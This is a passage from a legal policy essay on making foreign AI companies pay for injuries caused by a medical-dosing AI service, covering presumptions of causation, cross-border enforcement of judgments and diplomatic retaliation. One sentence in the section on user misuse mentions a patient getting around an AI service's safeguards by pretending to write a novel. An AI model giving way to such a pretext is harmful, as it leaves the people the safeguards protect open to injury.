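Singapore's haze law presumes that a company caused the haze once a claimant has proved certain facts about a fire. An AI counterpart might require a patient to prove four facts:

1. The service gave the advice to her or to someone caring for her.
2. Accepted medical guidance shows that the advice was dangerous for a patient like the one described to the service.
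3. She followed it.
4. She then suffered an injury that such advice typically causes.

The court would then presume that the service was defective and caused the injury, unless the deployer proved otherwise. It would extend the presumption to a developer if a public register, the deployer's records or other evidence showed that the developer's model was in use. This draft would help most of the patients, but it would also apply to some companies that did nothing wrong.

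Suppose the service uses three models from different developers. The first reads a photograph of the prescription, the second writes the answer and the third checks it. The first model misreads a handwritten 1 mg as 7 mg, and the second calculates correctly from the wrong figure. As drafted, the presumption would cover all three developers, including the maker of the second model, which worked properly. C could limit the presumption to a developer whose model, according to the deployer's logs, introduced the error or was supposed to catch it. If the deployer kept no such logs, it should pay alone, since it designed the system.

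A modified open-weight model creates another false positive. A clinic in C might download a reliable model and fine-tune it on badly kept notes, so that it gives wrong doses. The presumption should then apply to the clinic. Similarly, the directive treats anyone as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it. They escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part they did not modify, but this defence suits AI badly because fine-tuning can slightly alter the whole model. Testing the original model directly is better. Anyone can run it, so a patient could bring its developer into the case by showing that the model makes the same mistake without the clinic's changes.

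Users can also misuse a service. If a patient who weighs 50 kg tells it that she weighs 90 kg, the second fact protects the deployer, because the dose was right for the person she described. If she got around the safeguards by pretending to write a novel, the logs should show it. Developers already trace misuse in their own records. In September, for example, Anthropic (2026) published case studies of specific groups that had abused its models since December 2025. But C should not let companies treat every user error as misuse. The directive's preamble counts a user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable, and a medical service should question a weight of 500 kg.

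### Whether the presumption is fair

Companies will object that a court could make them pay without anyone showing what they did wrong. Disproving a defect is hard when even a model's developer cannot fully explain its answers. A small company might also settle a weak claim because it can't afford experts and lawyers in C. The presumption would also cover the 10 patients in the earlier example who would have bled anyway, unless the deployer could prove this from their blood tests.

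The main reply is that the defendants hold the records. They decide what to log, know what they tested, and can run the model thousands of times. Without a presumption, the patients bear the errors, and all 40 might lose because the deployer kept the evidence to itself. The directive was meant to avoid reversing the burden of proof altogether, and C's version would also leave the patient with much to prove.

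That reply is convincing for the deployer but not always for the developer. A developer that published its model's weights, or licensed a model that runs on the deployer's machines, may never have seen the patients' conversations. C should therefore apply the presumption only to a company that has the records needed to rebut it or had a legal duty to keep them. The patients could then rely on the presumption against the deployer, but against the developer only if the model ran on the developer's servers and the developer kept the logs or had to keep them. Otherwise, the patients would have to prove the model's defect themselves, using the deployer's logs and their own experts.

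## Collecting from a defendant abroad

Suppose both companies lose in C's court, which orders them to pay 40 patients $25,000 each. The companies own nothing in C that officials could seize, and officials in A and B act only on the orders of their own courts. The patients therefore need the courts in A and B to recognise the judgment, which means accepting it so that the patients can collect there. Without a treaty, each state decides which foreign judgments to recognise. Many are wary of judgments against companies that were never in the court's country, and C's law would produce a lot of these.

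### How foreign courts test a judgment

Where no treaty applies, courts in England, Singapore and several other common-law countries enforce a foreign judgment only if the defendant was present in the foreign country when the case began or submitted to its court. A defendant submits by agreeing to the court's jurisdiction or by arguing the merits there. An injury in the foreign country is not enough, even though English courts hear claims against foreigners over injuries in England.

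Selling over the internet isn't enough either. Andrew Ainsworth, who made the stormtrooper helmets for the first *Star Wars* film, sold replicas from England through a website, including between $8,000 and $30,000 worth to American customers. Lucasfilm won a $20 million judgment against him in California, but England's Court of Appeal refused to enforce it in 2009 because he had not been present in the United States. The deployer sells to patients in C in much the same way, so if B follows the English rule, the deployer could ignore C's court and keep its money.

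The English court had been just as strict with seriously injured claimants in 1990. More than 200 people exposed to asbestos at a Texas factory had won about $15 million from Cape, an English company whose group mined the asbestos in South Africa. Cape had an American marketing subsidiary, but the court held that this did not make Cape itself present in the United States. It also objected that the Texas judge had set an average award and let the claimants' lawyers divide the total. C's judges should therefore assess each patient's loss separately, even if neither company defends the case.

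Other countries enforce foreign judgments more readily. Canada's courts ask whether the foreign court had a real and substantial connection with the dispute or the defendant. Most American states have adopted one of two model laws that list acceptable links, such as an office in the foreign country, and let judges accept others. American judges often ask whether the foreign court would have had jurisdiction under American rules. Under that test, C's judgment against the deployer would have a good chance of being enforced, while its judgment against the developer would raise the question that *Asahi* left open about suppliers of components. China's courts require an appropriate connection between the foreign court and the dispute, as well as a treaty or reciprocity, so C could improve its residents' chances by enforcing Chinese judgments itself.

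Indonesia generally refuses to enforce foreign judgments. Listiningrum explains in *Transboundary civil litigation for victims of Southeast Asian haze pollution* that Article 436 of a colonial-era procedure code allows enforcement only where a law specifically provides for it. She doubts that a Singaporean haze victim could collect from an Indonesian company unless the two governments made an agreement. Thailand's position is similar. If B were either country, the patients would have to start a new lawsuit there and could use C's judgment only as evidence.

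The rule against collecting another state's fines, which has helped Clearview, does not usually cover compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1892 that the rule applies to laws meant to punish a wrong against the public, not laws that give an injured person a private remedy. C should therefore keep fines and compensation in separate judgments and have the compensation paid directly to the patients. A claim by C's government to recover the cost of treating them would be harder to enforce abroad, because a foreign judge might see it as a public claim.

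Courts can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with their own public policy. In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to stop people in France from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American site. A federal judge in California ruled that enforcing the order would violate the First Amendment, though an appeals court later overturned that ruling without deciding the free speech question. An order to pay for a hospital stay should trouble an American judge much less than an order to restrict a website, but the developer might still argue that a chatbot's answer is protected speech.

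### The 2019 Hague Convention

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation, has tried to replace some of these separate tests with a treaty. Its *Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2019) requires each party to enforce civil judgments from the others without reconsidering the merits, if the judgment meets at least one of the conditions in Article 5. A court may still refuse for a few reasons, including fraud, inadequate notice to the defendant and a manifest conflict with public policy. It may also refuse to enforce any part of the damages that exceeds the claimant's actual loss.

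HCCH (2026) counted 33 members bound by the convention in June. They are the EU, every EU country except Denmark, and Albania, Andorra, Montenegro, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. The United States signed in 2022 but had not ratified by August 2026. HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2025) lists neither China nor any Southeast Asian state as a party or signatory. The convention therefore does not currently help a patient collect from a developer in the United States or China, the two leading AI countries.

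C could join the treaty, but an existing party can decline to apply it to a new one (Lexology, *Hague Judgments Convention*, 2022). The treaty must also be in effect between the two countries when the lawsuit starts, so C would need to join before its residents sued.

The treaty excludes several kinds of AI harm. It doesn't apply to defamation, so it would not have covered the Australian mayor's claim over ChatGPT's false bribery story. It also excludes privacy and intellectual property, which rules out most disputes over scraped photographs or copied articles. It covers price-fixing judgments only if both the conduct and its effect occurred in the country that gave the judgment, so it excludes a cartel that met abroad.

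Physical injury does qualify under Article 5(1)(j), but only if the "act or omission directly causing such harm" occurred in the country that gave judgment, wherever the harm itself occurred. The official explanatory report, in HCCH's *Proceedings of the Twenty-Second Session* (2023), calls this a narrow basis and contrasts it with legal systems that also accept the place of harm, such as the EU's. C could therefore have a sound claim to legislate because the patients bled there, yet give a judgment that the treaty does not cover.

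The explanatory report discusses where the relevant act occurs in a claim against a foreign manufacturer. If the claim is about defective design or production, the act may have occurred where the manufacturer is. If the claim is that the manufacturer failed to warn people, the claimant might argue that the omission occurred where the product was sold or used. The report leaves the courts that apply the treaty to decide.

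### Where an AI system acts

The developer trained its model in A, so a judgment that the model was defective probably doesn't qualify. A judgment for failure to warn is not much more likely to qualify, because the developer dealt with the deployer in B and would argue that any warning was due there.

The case against the deployer is harder to decide. The deployer wrote the model's instructions in B, a server somewhere calculated the dose, and the answer appeared on a patient's phone in C. The patients could argue that an AI service, unlike a finished machine, does something new for each user, and that the harmful act was giving a particular dose to a particular person in C. The deployer would reply that the answer's arrival in C was only a consequence of what it did in B, and that the treaty was designed to disregard where consequences occur.

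The deployer probably has the stronger argument on that point. But the patients have a decent case on failure to warn, because the deployer knew it had subscribers in C and could have warned them there. Their lawyers should make that claim separately, and C's judge should rule on it expressly so that a foreign court can see the basis for the judgment.

If the deployer rented servers in C, the patients could argue that the calculation took place there. That would make their case much easier, even though the servers' location made no difference to their safety and the deployer could simply move them. In *The Jurisdictional Filters*, Weller (2024) asks whether such territorial tests are workable in the digital age or outdated, and revisits the Yahoo case as an example.

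The hospital whose records an AI agent deleted can plausibly argue that the act occurred in C. But the treaty covers damage only to tangible property, so it would not cover the loss of the records unless the agent also damaged the equipment.

Subscribers can try a claim in contract instead. Under the treaty, a judgment on a contractual obligation qualifies if it comes from the country where the company performed the obligation or should have, unless the company's activities clearly lacked a purposeful and substantial connection with that country. A subscriber could argue that the deployer owed her safe advice at home in C, but the deployer's terms may name B as the place of performance. A contract claim isn't available to the mother whose daughter held the subscription, and it doesn't help anyone against the developer.

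C could help subscribers more by requiring foreign AI services to state in their terms that customers *may* sue in C. A judgment qualifies under the treaty if it comes from a court that the parties chose in writing, as long as the choice was not exclusive. A clause saying that customers *must* sue in C would fall under a separate 2005 convention, which excludes consumer contracts.

A local presence is of limited help. A judgment qualifies if it arises from the work of the defendant's branch in C, but HCCH noted in a 2018 draft of the explanatory report that this appears to exclude subsidiaries. A separate company acting as local representative would probably not count either. A developer also does not submit to C's court by staying away or by appearing only to dispute jurisdiction.

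### Chevron in Ecuador

Villagers in the Ecuadorian Amazon have spent more than 30 years seeking compensation for oil pollution by Texaco, which Chevron later bought. They first sued in New York in 1993, but Texaco persuaded the American courts that the case belonged in Ecuador. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2nd Circuit Shields Chevron From $9.5B Verdict* reports that the company promised to abide by Ecuador's judgment to get the case moved, then later called the promise void because of fraud. In 2011, an Ecuadorian court awarded $8.646 billion for the damage, plus 10% for the organisation representing the villagers. Ecuador's highest court later struck out the punitive damages, leaving a total of about $9.5 billion.

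Chevron had very little in Ecuador to seize, so the villagers' lawyers tried to collect in Argentina, Brazil and Canada. An Argentine court froze the assets of Chevron's local subsidiary in 2012, but the country's Supreme Court lifted the freeze the next year. Brazil refused to recognize the Ecuadorian judgment. Canada's Supreme Court let the claim proceed, but in 2018 Ontario's Court of Appeal held that Chevron Canada was a separate company and did not owe its parent's debt.

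In 2014, a US federal judge found that the villagers' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, had obtained the judgment by fraud. According to JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules for Chevron in Ecuador pollution case* (2016), the judge found that Donziger's team had secretly written the judgment and offered the Ecuadorian judge $500,000 to sign it. The Second Circuit upheld the decision in 2016, noting that the defendants had not challenged the factual findings on appeal, according to Justia's *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2016). The order stops Donziger and two of the villagers from profiting from the judgment but leaves it in place. The same court had earlier overturned a worldwide ban on enforcing the judgment, according to Justia's *Chevron Corp. v. Donziger* (2012).

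Arbitrators in The Hague also declared the judgment fraudulent in 2018, and later ordered Ecuador to pay Chevron $220 million for letting it stand. Inside Climate News' *Latest Twist in Chevron's Amazon Pollution Saga* adds that the lawyers either denied the alleged acts or said they were legal in Ecuador at the time, and that Chevron never denied Texaco's pollution. In July 2026, Chevron asked an American court to enforce the award, which *Chevron asks US court to enforce $224 million Ecuador award* (Martinez, 2026) puts at $224 million. The villagers have still received nothing from their judgment.

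The fraud makes the case a poor guide to how United States courts would treat an honest judgment. The Canadian ruling is more worrying for C because it rested on the separation between parent and subsidiary and would have been the same without any fraud. If the developer in A set up a subsidiary in C to sell some other service, the patients could not assume that they could collect from the subsidiary. C's statute would have to make the subsidiary expressly liable, which would be fair only if the subsidiary had helped supply the model.

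### Collecting without a foreign court

C does not need a foreign court to recognize its judgment if it can find assets to seize or someone to pursue on its own territory. It has several ways to do this, but they all work only if the company does business in C or wants to.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing local assets and debts | Companies with property in C or customers who owe them money | Free services, and companies that leave in time |
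| Making importers and local deployers pay first | Clinics, resellers and other businesses in C | Foreign services that patients buy directly |
| Compulsory insurance or deposits | Companies willing to pay to enter the market | Companies that ignore the rule, and developers that sell nothing in C |
| Blocking companies that don't pay | Services that value their users in C | Companies for which C is a small market, and models people have already downloaded |
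| Orders to payment, app-store and cloud companies | Paid services and apps | Free websites, and models that run on users' own machines |

**Local assets and debts.** A court in C can order anyone there who owes the deployer money to pay the patients instead. If 5,000 subscribers in C each pay the deployer $10 a month through a local payment company, the court could redirect that $50,000 a month, and the 40 patients would have their $1 million in 20 months. The deployer would presumably stop selling in C long before then, so C should let its judges freeze incoming payments early in a strong case, before the deployer can arrange to receive them elsewhere.

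The developer has no such income in C, but it may have registered trade marks there. IISD's *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million in decade-old arbitration* records that Chevron claimed $85 million for the seizure of its trade marks and other intellectual property in Ecuador. A well-known AI company might pay a modest judgment to keep control of its name in C, but a seized trade mark would be hard to sell for a high price.

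**Importers and local deployers.** When a clinic in C has to pay the patient first, the clinic is left to pursue the foreign company for reimbursement. Its claim may be easier to collect than the patient's, because it can withhold fees it owes the company and can insist on an arbitration clause when it signs the contract. Most countries enforce foreign arbitration awards under the New York Convention even if they do not enforce foreign judgments. Sasmoyo's *Enforcement of Foreign Judgments, Arbitral Awards in Indonesia* confirms that Indonesia is one of them.

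C could give patients the same advantage. It could require foreign AI services to let patients choose arbitration in C at the company's expense, and exempt this scheme from any general ban on arbitration clauses in consumer contracts. Patients might then be able to collect an award in countries that do not enforce C's judgments. However, some countries apply the New York Convention only to commercial disputes, and their courts might not treat a patient's injury claim as commercial.

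**Insurance and deposits.** Oil tankers provide the best precedent for compulsory insurance. Under a treaty dating from 1969, a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must be insured against pollution, and people harmed by a spill can sue the insurer directly. Member states must require an insurance certificate from every such ship that enters their ports, including ships registered in countries outside the treaty. This means that even a shipowner with no assets in the country must have insurance that can pay for a spill there.

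C could require a certificate before an AI service may advertise, take payments or appear in an app store there, since it has no port where it can inspect the service. The insurer should have assets in C, and the patients must be able to claim from it even if the deployer broke the policy's conditions. Cover may be expensive or unavailable at first, since some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from ordinary liability policies. A deposit avoids that problem but ties up money, which is harder on small companies. C could set the amount by the number of users and the danger of the service, so a translation app would pay little and a dosing service much more.

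Blocking a company from C's market until it pays a judgment gives it a reason to pay only if it wants to return. C's government may also be reluctant to block the service, because the thousands of other residents who use it may matter more to the government than several dozen injured patients. The threat is therefore more credible against a medical app with many competitors than against a general chatbot that half the country uses at work.

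Orders to a foreign service's business partners can target it more precisely. In 2006, the United States passed a law requiring banks and payment companies to block payments to illegal gambling sites, many of them based abroad. PartyGaming, a listed company in Gibraltar that earned most of its revenue from Americans, announced it would leave the American market, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. Some privately owned competitors found other ways to take payments and stayed until American prosecutors charged their founders in 2011. Payment orders can therefore drive out a respectable company quickly, but a determined one may stay for years, even in a market as large as the United States.

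Singapore can restrict a plantation company's business partners before any court has found the company responsible. C could use a similar power more fairly to collect debts. A judge would list a company only after it had failed to pay a final judgment, and would remove it once the patients had their money. The judge could order app stores to stop offering the deployer's app in C, and payment companies to stop handling subscriptions from C. Cloud companies are harder to use this way. C can instruct a data centre on its own territory, but ordering an international cloud company to cut off the deployer's servers in B would interfere with a service that people in B are entitled to use.

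An open-weight developer with no business in C escapes all of these measures, though C could require clinics that use its model to carry insurance. C may be able to collect from an open-weight developer that does other business there. Meta, for example, has released open-weight models and also sells advertising in most of the world, so many countries have local companies that owe it money. The developers that C cannot reach are mainly those that sell no other product there, including many universities and small laboratories.

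### Suing where the defendant is based

The patients could instead sue each company in its own country, where a judgment needs no recognition. Listiningrum argues that this is the most effective course for victims of the haze. Indonesian courts have accepted foreign claimants when the dispute has a link with Indonesia, and they allow group claims over environmental damage. The law makes polluters liable without proof of fault. Residents of North Sumatra won 50 billion rupiah (several million dollars) for haze damage in such a group claim. A judge can also add a penalty for each day a company delays complying.

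Listiningrum's argument is persuasive about the right to sue but less so about collecting damages. In 2014, an Indonesian court ordered Kallista Alam, a palm-oil company, to pay 366 billion rupiah for burning peatland, and Indonesia's own government was still trying to collect years later. A foreign café owner could expect at least as much trouble. The advantages she describes also exist mostly in environmental law. If B were Indonesia, patients suing over medical advice would generally have to prove fault.

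The case for suing in the developer's home country is stronger if the developer is American. American courts always have jurisdiction over a company where it is incorporated or has its main offices. Lawyers there often work for a share of the award, and a claimant who loses does not usually have to pay the other side's lawyers. Before trial, the patients could demand the developer's internal emails and test results, which a court in C would struggle to obtain. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims and British Columbia's government have both sued OpenAI in California.

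American law on the merits is unsettled. In 1991, the Ninth Circuit held that a publisher was not liable to two mushroom pickers who needed liver transplants after relying on its encyclopaedia, because the court treated the book's contents as ideas, not as a product. But it distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which pilots use as tools, and suggested that software that fails to give the result it was designed for might also be a product. A service that calculates doses is much more like a chart than an encyclopaedia.

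A Florida case offers some support for the patients' claim against the developer. The mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot sued that company and Google. In May 2025, a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims and let her argue that Google was liable as a component supplier. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether she was right.

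Foreign claimants also risk having an American court dismiss their case before considering the merits. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1981 that a foreigner's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a resident's when the defendant argues that another country would be more suitable. The patients would have to explain why A is a sensible place to sue, and their best reason is that the developer's engineers and test records are there.

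If the judge keeps the case, C's statute could still be useful, because many American states start from the law of the place of injury. The judge might apply C's standard of liability but treat its presumptions as procedural and replace them with American rules. C should therefore write the presumptions into the definition of liability as far as it can, not only into its rules of evidence.

The main obstacle to recognition in A disappears if the judge sends the case to C on condition that the developer accepts the jurisdiction of C's court, as Union Carbide had to do in India. The patients should also ask the judge to make the developer promise to pay any final judgment. The promise needs careful wording, because Texaco had kept the right to contest an Ecuadorian judgment on any ground that New York's recognition law allowed. An exception for fraud is reasonable, but the promise should stop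 the developer from arguing later that C's court lacked jurisdiction over it. These conditions would not secure payment from the deployer, which the patients would probably have to sue separately in B.

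## How other states respond

If C makes foreign AI companies pay, their governments may object. The fifth premise of the argument for a backstop is that C can tolerate the consequences. Governments have responded to one another's extraterritorial laws in four main ways. The mildest is a protest, through diplomats or in court. A blocking statute forbids compliance with the foreign law or denies it legal effect. A clawback law lets a company that has paid a foreign judgment sue in its home courts to recover some or all of the money from the winner. Retaliation penalizes the other country in a separate matter, such as trade or visas.

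### From protest to retaliation

Protesting against another state's extraterritorial law takes little effort and sometimes works. In *Empagran*, the vitamin cartel case, Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and several other governments filed briefs with the U.S. Supreme Court. They objected that foreign buyers would use American triple damages to bypass the less generous remedies available elsewhere, and that cartel members would be less willing to confess if doing so exposed them to such claims. They did not object to the ban on price-fixing itself. The Court cited the governments' objections when it ruled against the buyers.

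The European Union used a blocking statute against an American law that, like C's, makes foreign companies pay private claimants. Title III of the Helms–Burton Act of 1996 lets Americans whose property Cuba confiscated sue companies that use it, even if they do so entirely outside the United States. Courts can triple the damages. The EU forbade European companies to comply, barred its own courts from enforcing the judgments and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Successive American presidents then suspended the right to sue, six months at a time, until May 2019, so the law gave claimants nothing for nearly 23 years.

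The best-documented clawback concerns newspaper printing presses. An Iowa jury found in 2003 that Tokyo Kikai Seisakusho, a Japanese manufacturer, had sold presses in the United States at unfairly low prices to harm an American competitor, Goss. Under a 1916 statute, the court tripled the damages to more than $31 million. The WTO had ruled against that statute, and in 2004 Japan's parliament let the manufacturer sue in Japan to recover the full amount with interest. Goss persuaded an Iowa judge to forbid the manufacturer from suing, but an appeals court lifted the ban in 2007.

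A clawback law in A would probably not deter the patients, because they own nothing in A that its courts could seize. It might deter a hospital chain in C that had its own claim against the developer and did business in A.

Retaliation can work much faster. Canada had introduced a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. President Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June and threatened new tariffs. Canada dropped the tax two days later, and the talks resumed.

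### The uranium cartel and Britain's 1980 Act

Britain's blocking and clawback law grew out of a dispute over uranium. In 1972, producers from Australia, Britain, Canada, France and South Africa formed a cartel, with the Canadian government's active support. The United States had barred foreign uranium from its reactors, so several of these governments saw the cartel as self-defence. The price rose from about $6 a pound to about $40 by 1976, though the oil crisis also increased demand.

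Westinghouse, an American company that built reactors, had promised power companies cheap uranium that it had not yet bought. It stopped honouring those contracts, and in 1976 it sued 29 uranium producers in a Chicago court for triple damages. Australia and Canada banned the release of documents, and Britain's highest court refused to make the mining company Rio Tinto-Zinc give evidence. Nine foreign producers ignored the lawsuit. Four governments argued on appeal that American courts had no jurisdiction over the case, but in February 1980 the Seventh Circuit rejected the argument and rebuked them for making it.

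Parliament passed the Protection of Trading Interests Act the next month. It lets a minister forbid companies in Britain to comply with foreign trade measures that threaten British trading interests, though ministers have rarely used this power. It also has two rules on multiple damages. Suppose an American court finds that a British company caused a loss of $10 million and triples the award to $30 million. British courts may not enforce any of it, including the first $10 million. If the company has already paid, it can sue in Britain to recover the extra $20 million, unless the case was about business it did entirely in the United States. No company appears to have recovered money this way, perhaps because suing is only worthwhile if whoever won the American award has assets in Britain.

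The Act would not prevent a British court from enforcing an award of $25,000 for a patient's actual loss, because that award is not multiple damages. If C's parliament tripled the award to $75,000 to punish the companies, the patient could not collect any of it in Britain.

Relations improved in the following decades. The United States signed competition agreements with Australia in 1982, Canada in 1984 and the European Community in 1991. Under the 1991 agreement, each side tells the other about cases that affect the other's important interests, and can ask the other to act first against a cartel on its own territory. Governments also came to agree about cartels, which probably mattered more. Britain made price-fixing a crime in 2002, so by the time of *Empagran* it had little reason to defend the cartel and objected only to who could sue and for how much.

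### Singapore and Indonesia in 2026

In October 2026, Singapore enforced its haze law against companies in Indonesia, and within days Indonesia cut its gas exports to Singapore. The cut looks like retaliation, though the order of events makes that less certain.

- On 10 October, Syahganda Nainggolan, head of Indonesia's Government Communications Agency, answered criticism of the haze by saying that Indonesia's forests also supply Singapore and Malaysia with oxygen. Abdullah (2026), in *Singapore appreciates efforts by Prabowo and his administration to solve haze issue*, reports the remark.
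- On 16 October, Singapore sent its first preventive notices of the year, to seven companies in Indonesia, according to AsiaOne's *NEA issues notices to 7 firms in Indonesia linked to fires* (2026). It announced three more on 19 October. That day, Senior Minister K. Shanmugam called the oxygen remark disappointing but praised President Prabowo Subianto's efforts against the fires.
- On 21 October, Prabowo hit back at countries that "insult" Indonesia. The next day, the energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, threatened to stop energy exports to countries that did not respect it. Eco-Business' *Indonesia signals gas export curbs for countries that do not ‘respect’ it* covers both statements.
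- On 23 October, Singapore demanded information from ten companies registered there, and Indonesia's gas regulator announced a cut in exports to Singapore. AsiaOne's *Indonesia cuts natural gas exports to Singapore as it prioritises domestic demand* (2026) reports that the cut began on 24 October.
- On 27 October, the press reported that Indonesia's deputy minister for pilgrimages had urged pilgrims travelling to Saudi Arabia not to change planes in Singapore or Malaysia. The same day, the Indonesian and Singaporean foreign ministers announced a joint task force to hold businesses to account for the fires, according to The Star's *Indonesian, Singapore foreign ministers meet amid spat over haze, gas* (2026).
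- On 28 October, Singapore summoned the companies' leaders and said it would seek wider powers of investigation, as Ang and Hamzah (2026) report in *Singapore summons, warns leaders of 10 firms probed for haze links*. Two days later came news that Bahlil had accused Singapore of reselling Indonesian liquefied gas. He gave no evidence.
- On 4 November, Singapore's parliament passed the tougher haze law.
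- On 15 November, Prabowo apologised to Singapore and Malaysia at an ASEAN meeting, in remarks that newspapers carried the next day.

The gas cut was small. Bahlil put it at 31 million cubic feet a day, about 8% of the gas Indonesia sends by pipeline, and said the contracts would have allowed nearly 10% (Arshad and Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesia defends gas export cuts, says existing contracts have not been breached*). Singapore's energy regulator put the loss at less than 2% of the country's daily gas demand, over 18 days. Bahlil attributed the cut to maintenance and demand at home, but he also told Singapore not to "lecture Indonesia" about honouring contracts and raised the possibility of *force majeure*, which can excuse a party from a contract altogether.

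None of these reports says that Indonesia cut the gas because of the haze law. *Ministers up ante in RI-Singapore row* (Tanamal and Karyza, 2026) treats the gas cut as part of a dispute that began with the haze itself. In *Singapore braces as Indonesia slaps back at neighbours amid haze, political woes* (Kok and Widianto, 2026), Syahganda says the cut only "coincided with a seemingly tense situation." Analysts quoted in the same article linked the angry statements to both complaints about the haze and Prabowo's troubles at home. His approval rating had fallen from 81.2% in late 2025 to 44.5%, and Indonesians were protesting in several cities over the fires.

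The deputy minister gave other reasons for the advice to pilgrims. He wanted about 70,000 travellers to use Indonesian airlines and avoid risks from the conflict in the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *Indonesia urges umrah pilgrims to avoid Singapore, Malaysia transit flights* (2026). Khalisha's *RI urges umrah pilgrims to avoid Singapore, Malaysia transit flights* (2026) adds that he presented the advice as a matter of economic sovereignty.

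The most likely explanation is that Indonesian ministers resented public criticism and had domestic reasons to show it. The advice also covered Malaysia, which had complained about the haze but has no haze law. Syahganda's oxygen remark came six days before Singapore's first notice. Still, the threats over gas followed within a week of the notices, so the law may have added to the resentment. The cut affected only Singapore, but the regulator's chief explained that the pipelines run nowhere else.

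Singapore did not suffer much from the dispute, whatever its cause. By 29 October, Indonesia's investment minister was saying that commitments between the two countries remained in place, according to Antara News' *Indonesia says haze, gas issues will not derail Singapore investment* (2026). Antara describes the task force as a way to improve fire management and does not mention holding companies to account, so the two governments may have wanted slightly different things from it. Reuters' *Indonesia president conveys apology to Singapore, Malaysia over wildfire haze* (2026) reports that Prabowo also promised firm action against companies linked to the fires, eleven days after Singapore toughened its law.

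C should not count on such a mild outcome. Singapore invested $17.4 billion in Indonesia in 2025, more than any other country, and much of Indonesia's imported fuel and internet traffic passes through Singapore. If C depends on B for gas and B needs nothing from C, a similar dispute could go much worse for C.

### American and Chinese countermeasures

In a memorandum of 21 February 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against governments that impose discriminatory or disproportionate taxes, fines or other burdens on American companies. The memorandum was mainly about digital services taxes and European technology rules, but "other burdens" could include an order to pay damages.

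The governments affected have reacted differently. Canada, which dropped its tax in two days, sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. South Korea promised in November 2025 that its rules for online platforms would not discriminate against American companies. Brazil, which sends only about an eighth of its exports to the United States, did not give in. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because of court orders against American social media companies, and his trade representative began investigating Brazil's digital policies. A few weeks earlier, Brazil's Supreme Court had ruled that such companies could be liable for some of their users' posts. The ruling remained in force, and in September Brazil added a law on children's safety online. By the end of the year, the United States had exempted coffee and beef from the extra tariff and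 lifted sanctions on the judge behind many of the orders.

The EU also kept its rules. The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. In response, the US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees or restrictions and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral. On 23 December, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the act, and the other four worked for groups that campaign against online hate or disinformation. The Commission condemned the bans and did not withdraw the fine.

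The United States has also put pressure on the EU over civil liability for harm in supply chains. A 2024 EU directive would have made large companies, including some American ones, liable to people harmed by human rights abuses or pollution in their supply chains. In March 2025, a US Senate bill proposed to bar some American companies from complying. In a joint trade statement that August, the EU promised to propose changes to the directive's common liability rules, which it later removed. But the European Commission had first suggested removing them in February 2025, mainly to reduce costs for European business, so American pressure probably reinforced a decision that the EU was already close to making.

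The American measure most likely to affect AI judgments is the SPEECH Act. Congress passed it in 2010 after an English court ordered the American writer Rachel Ehrenfeld to pay damages to a Saudi businessman over a book that had sold 23 copies in England. American courts may not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would also have lost in an American court. Britain's response was conciliatory. Since January 2014, English courts have been able to hear a defamation claim against most foreign defendants only if England is clearly the most appropriate place for it.

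The SPEECH Act could defeat a claim like the Australian mayor's over ChatGPT's false bribery story, but it doesn't cover bodily injury. Some state legislators want to go further. The GRANITE Act, a bill introduced in Wyoming in 2026, would let people sue foreign governments that try to punish speech protected in the United States. Such bills may achieve little even if they pass, because federal law gives foreign states broad immunity from lawsuits.

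China has adopted several blocking rules since 2021. Under rules from its commerce ministry, a Chinese company must report within 30 days if a foreign law stops it from doing normal business with a third country. The ministry can then forbid the company to comply, and a company that loses money because someone obeyed the foreign law can sue that person in China. C's law would not fit this description, because it would make a developer pay compensation without restricting its trade with anyone. A revised foreign trade law, in force since March 2026, gives the government wider powers to retaliate, and regulations from April 2026 cover improper foreign jurisdiction more generally. China could more plausibly use these against C, although its own data-protection law also covers companies abroad.

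### No known response to an AI liability law

No government appears to have blocked or retaliated against another country's law on liability for AI harm, but governments have had little to respond to. Vietnam's AI law is less than a year old, and the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not yet apply to any product. The EU withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability while the American government was criticising European AI rules, but the Commission denied giving in to pressure.

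There is no public sign that the American government has punished Canada or India for letting news publishers' lawsuits against OpenAI continue in Ontario and Delhi. This offers C some reassurance, but neither court has yet ordered OpenAI to pay damages. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge AI laws passed by American states, so he would probably not welcome one from C.

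### The trade-law objection

A or B could also argue that C's law discriminates against foreign suppliers. Under the WTO's agreement on services, a country must treat foreign suppliers no less favourably than its own, but only in the sectors it has agreed to open. C should therefore check whether it has made commitments on health or computer services.

The liability rule is easy to defend if it applies equally to a dosing service from C's own capital. It would fall mostly on foreign companies if C has few AI companies of its own, but that alone does not prove discrimination. The supporting measures are harder to defend. Requiring a deposit only from foreign companies openly treats them differently. C could instead require a deposit or insurance from every company that lacks enough assets in the country to pay a typical judgment. This requirement would cover some local start-ups but exempt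 an established foreign company with property in C.

Requiring a local representative could also conflict with the CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement that prohibits members from making foreign service suppliers open a representative office as a condition of selling across the border. An agent who only receives court papers is arguably not an office, but the role looks more like one if the representative must also pay compensation and keep records.

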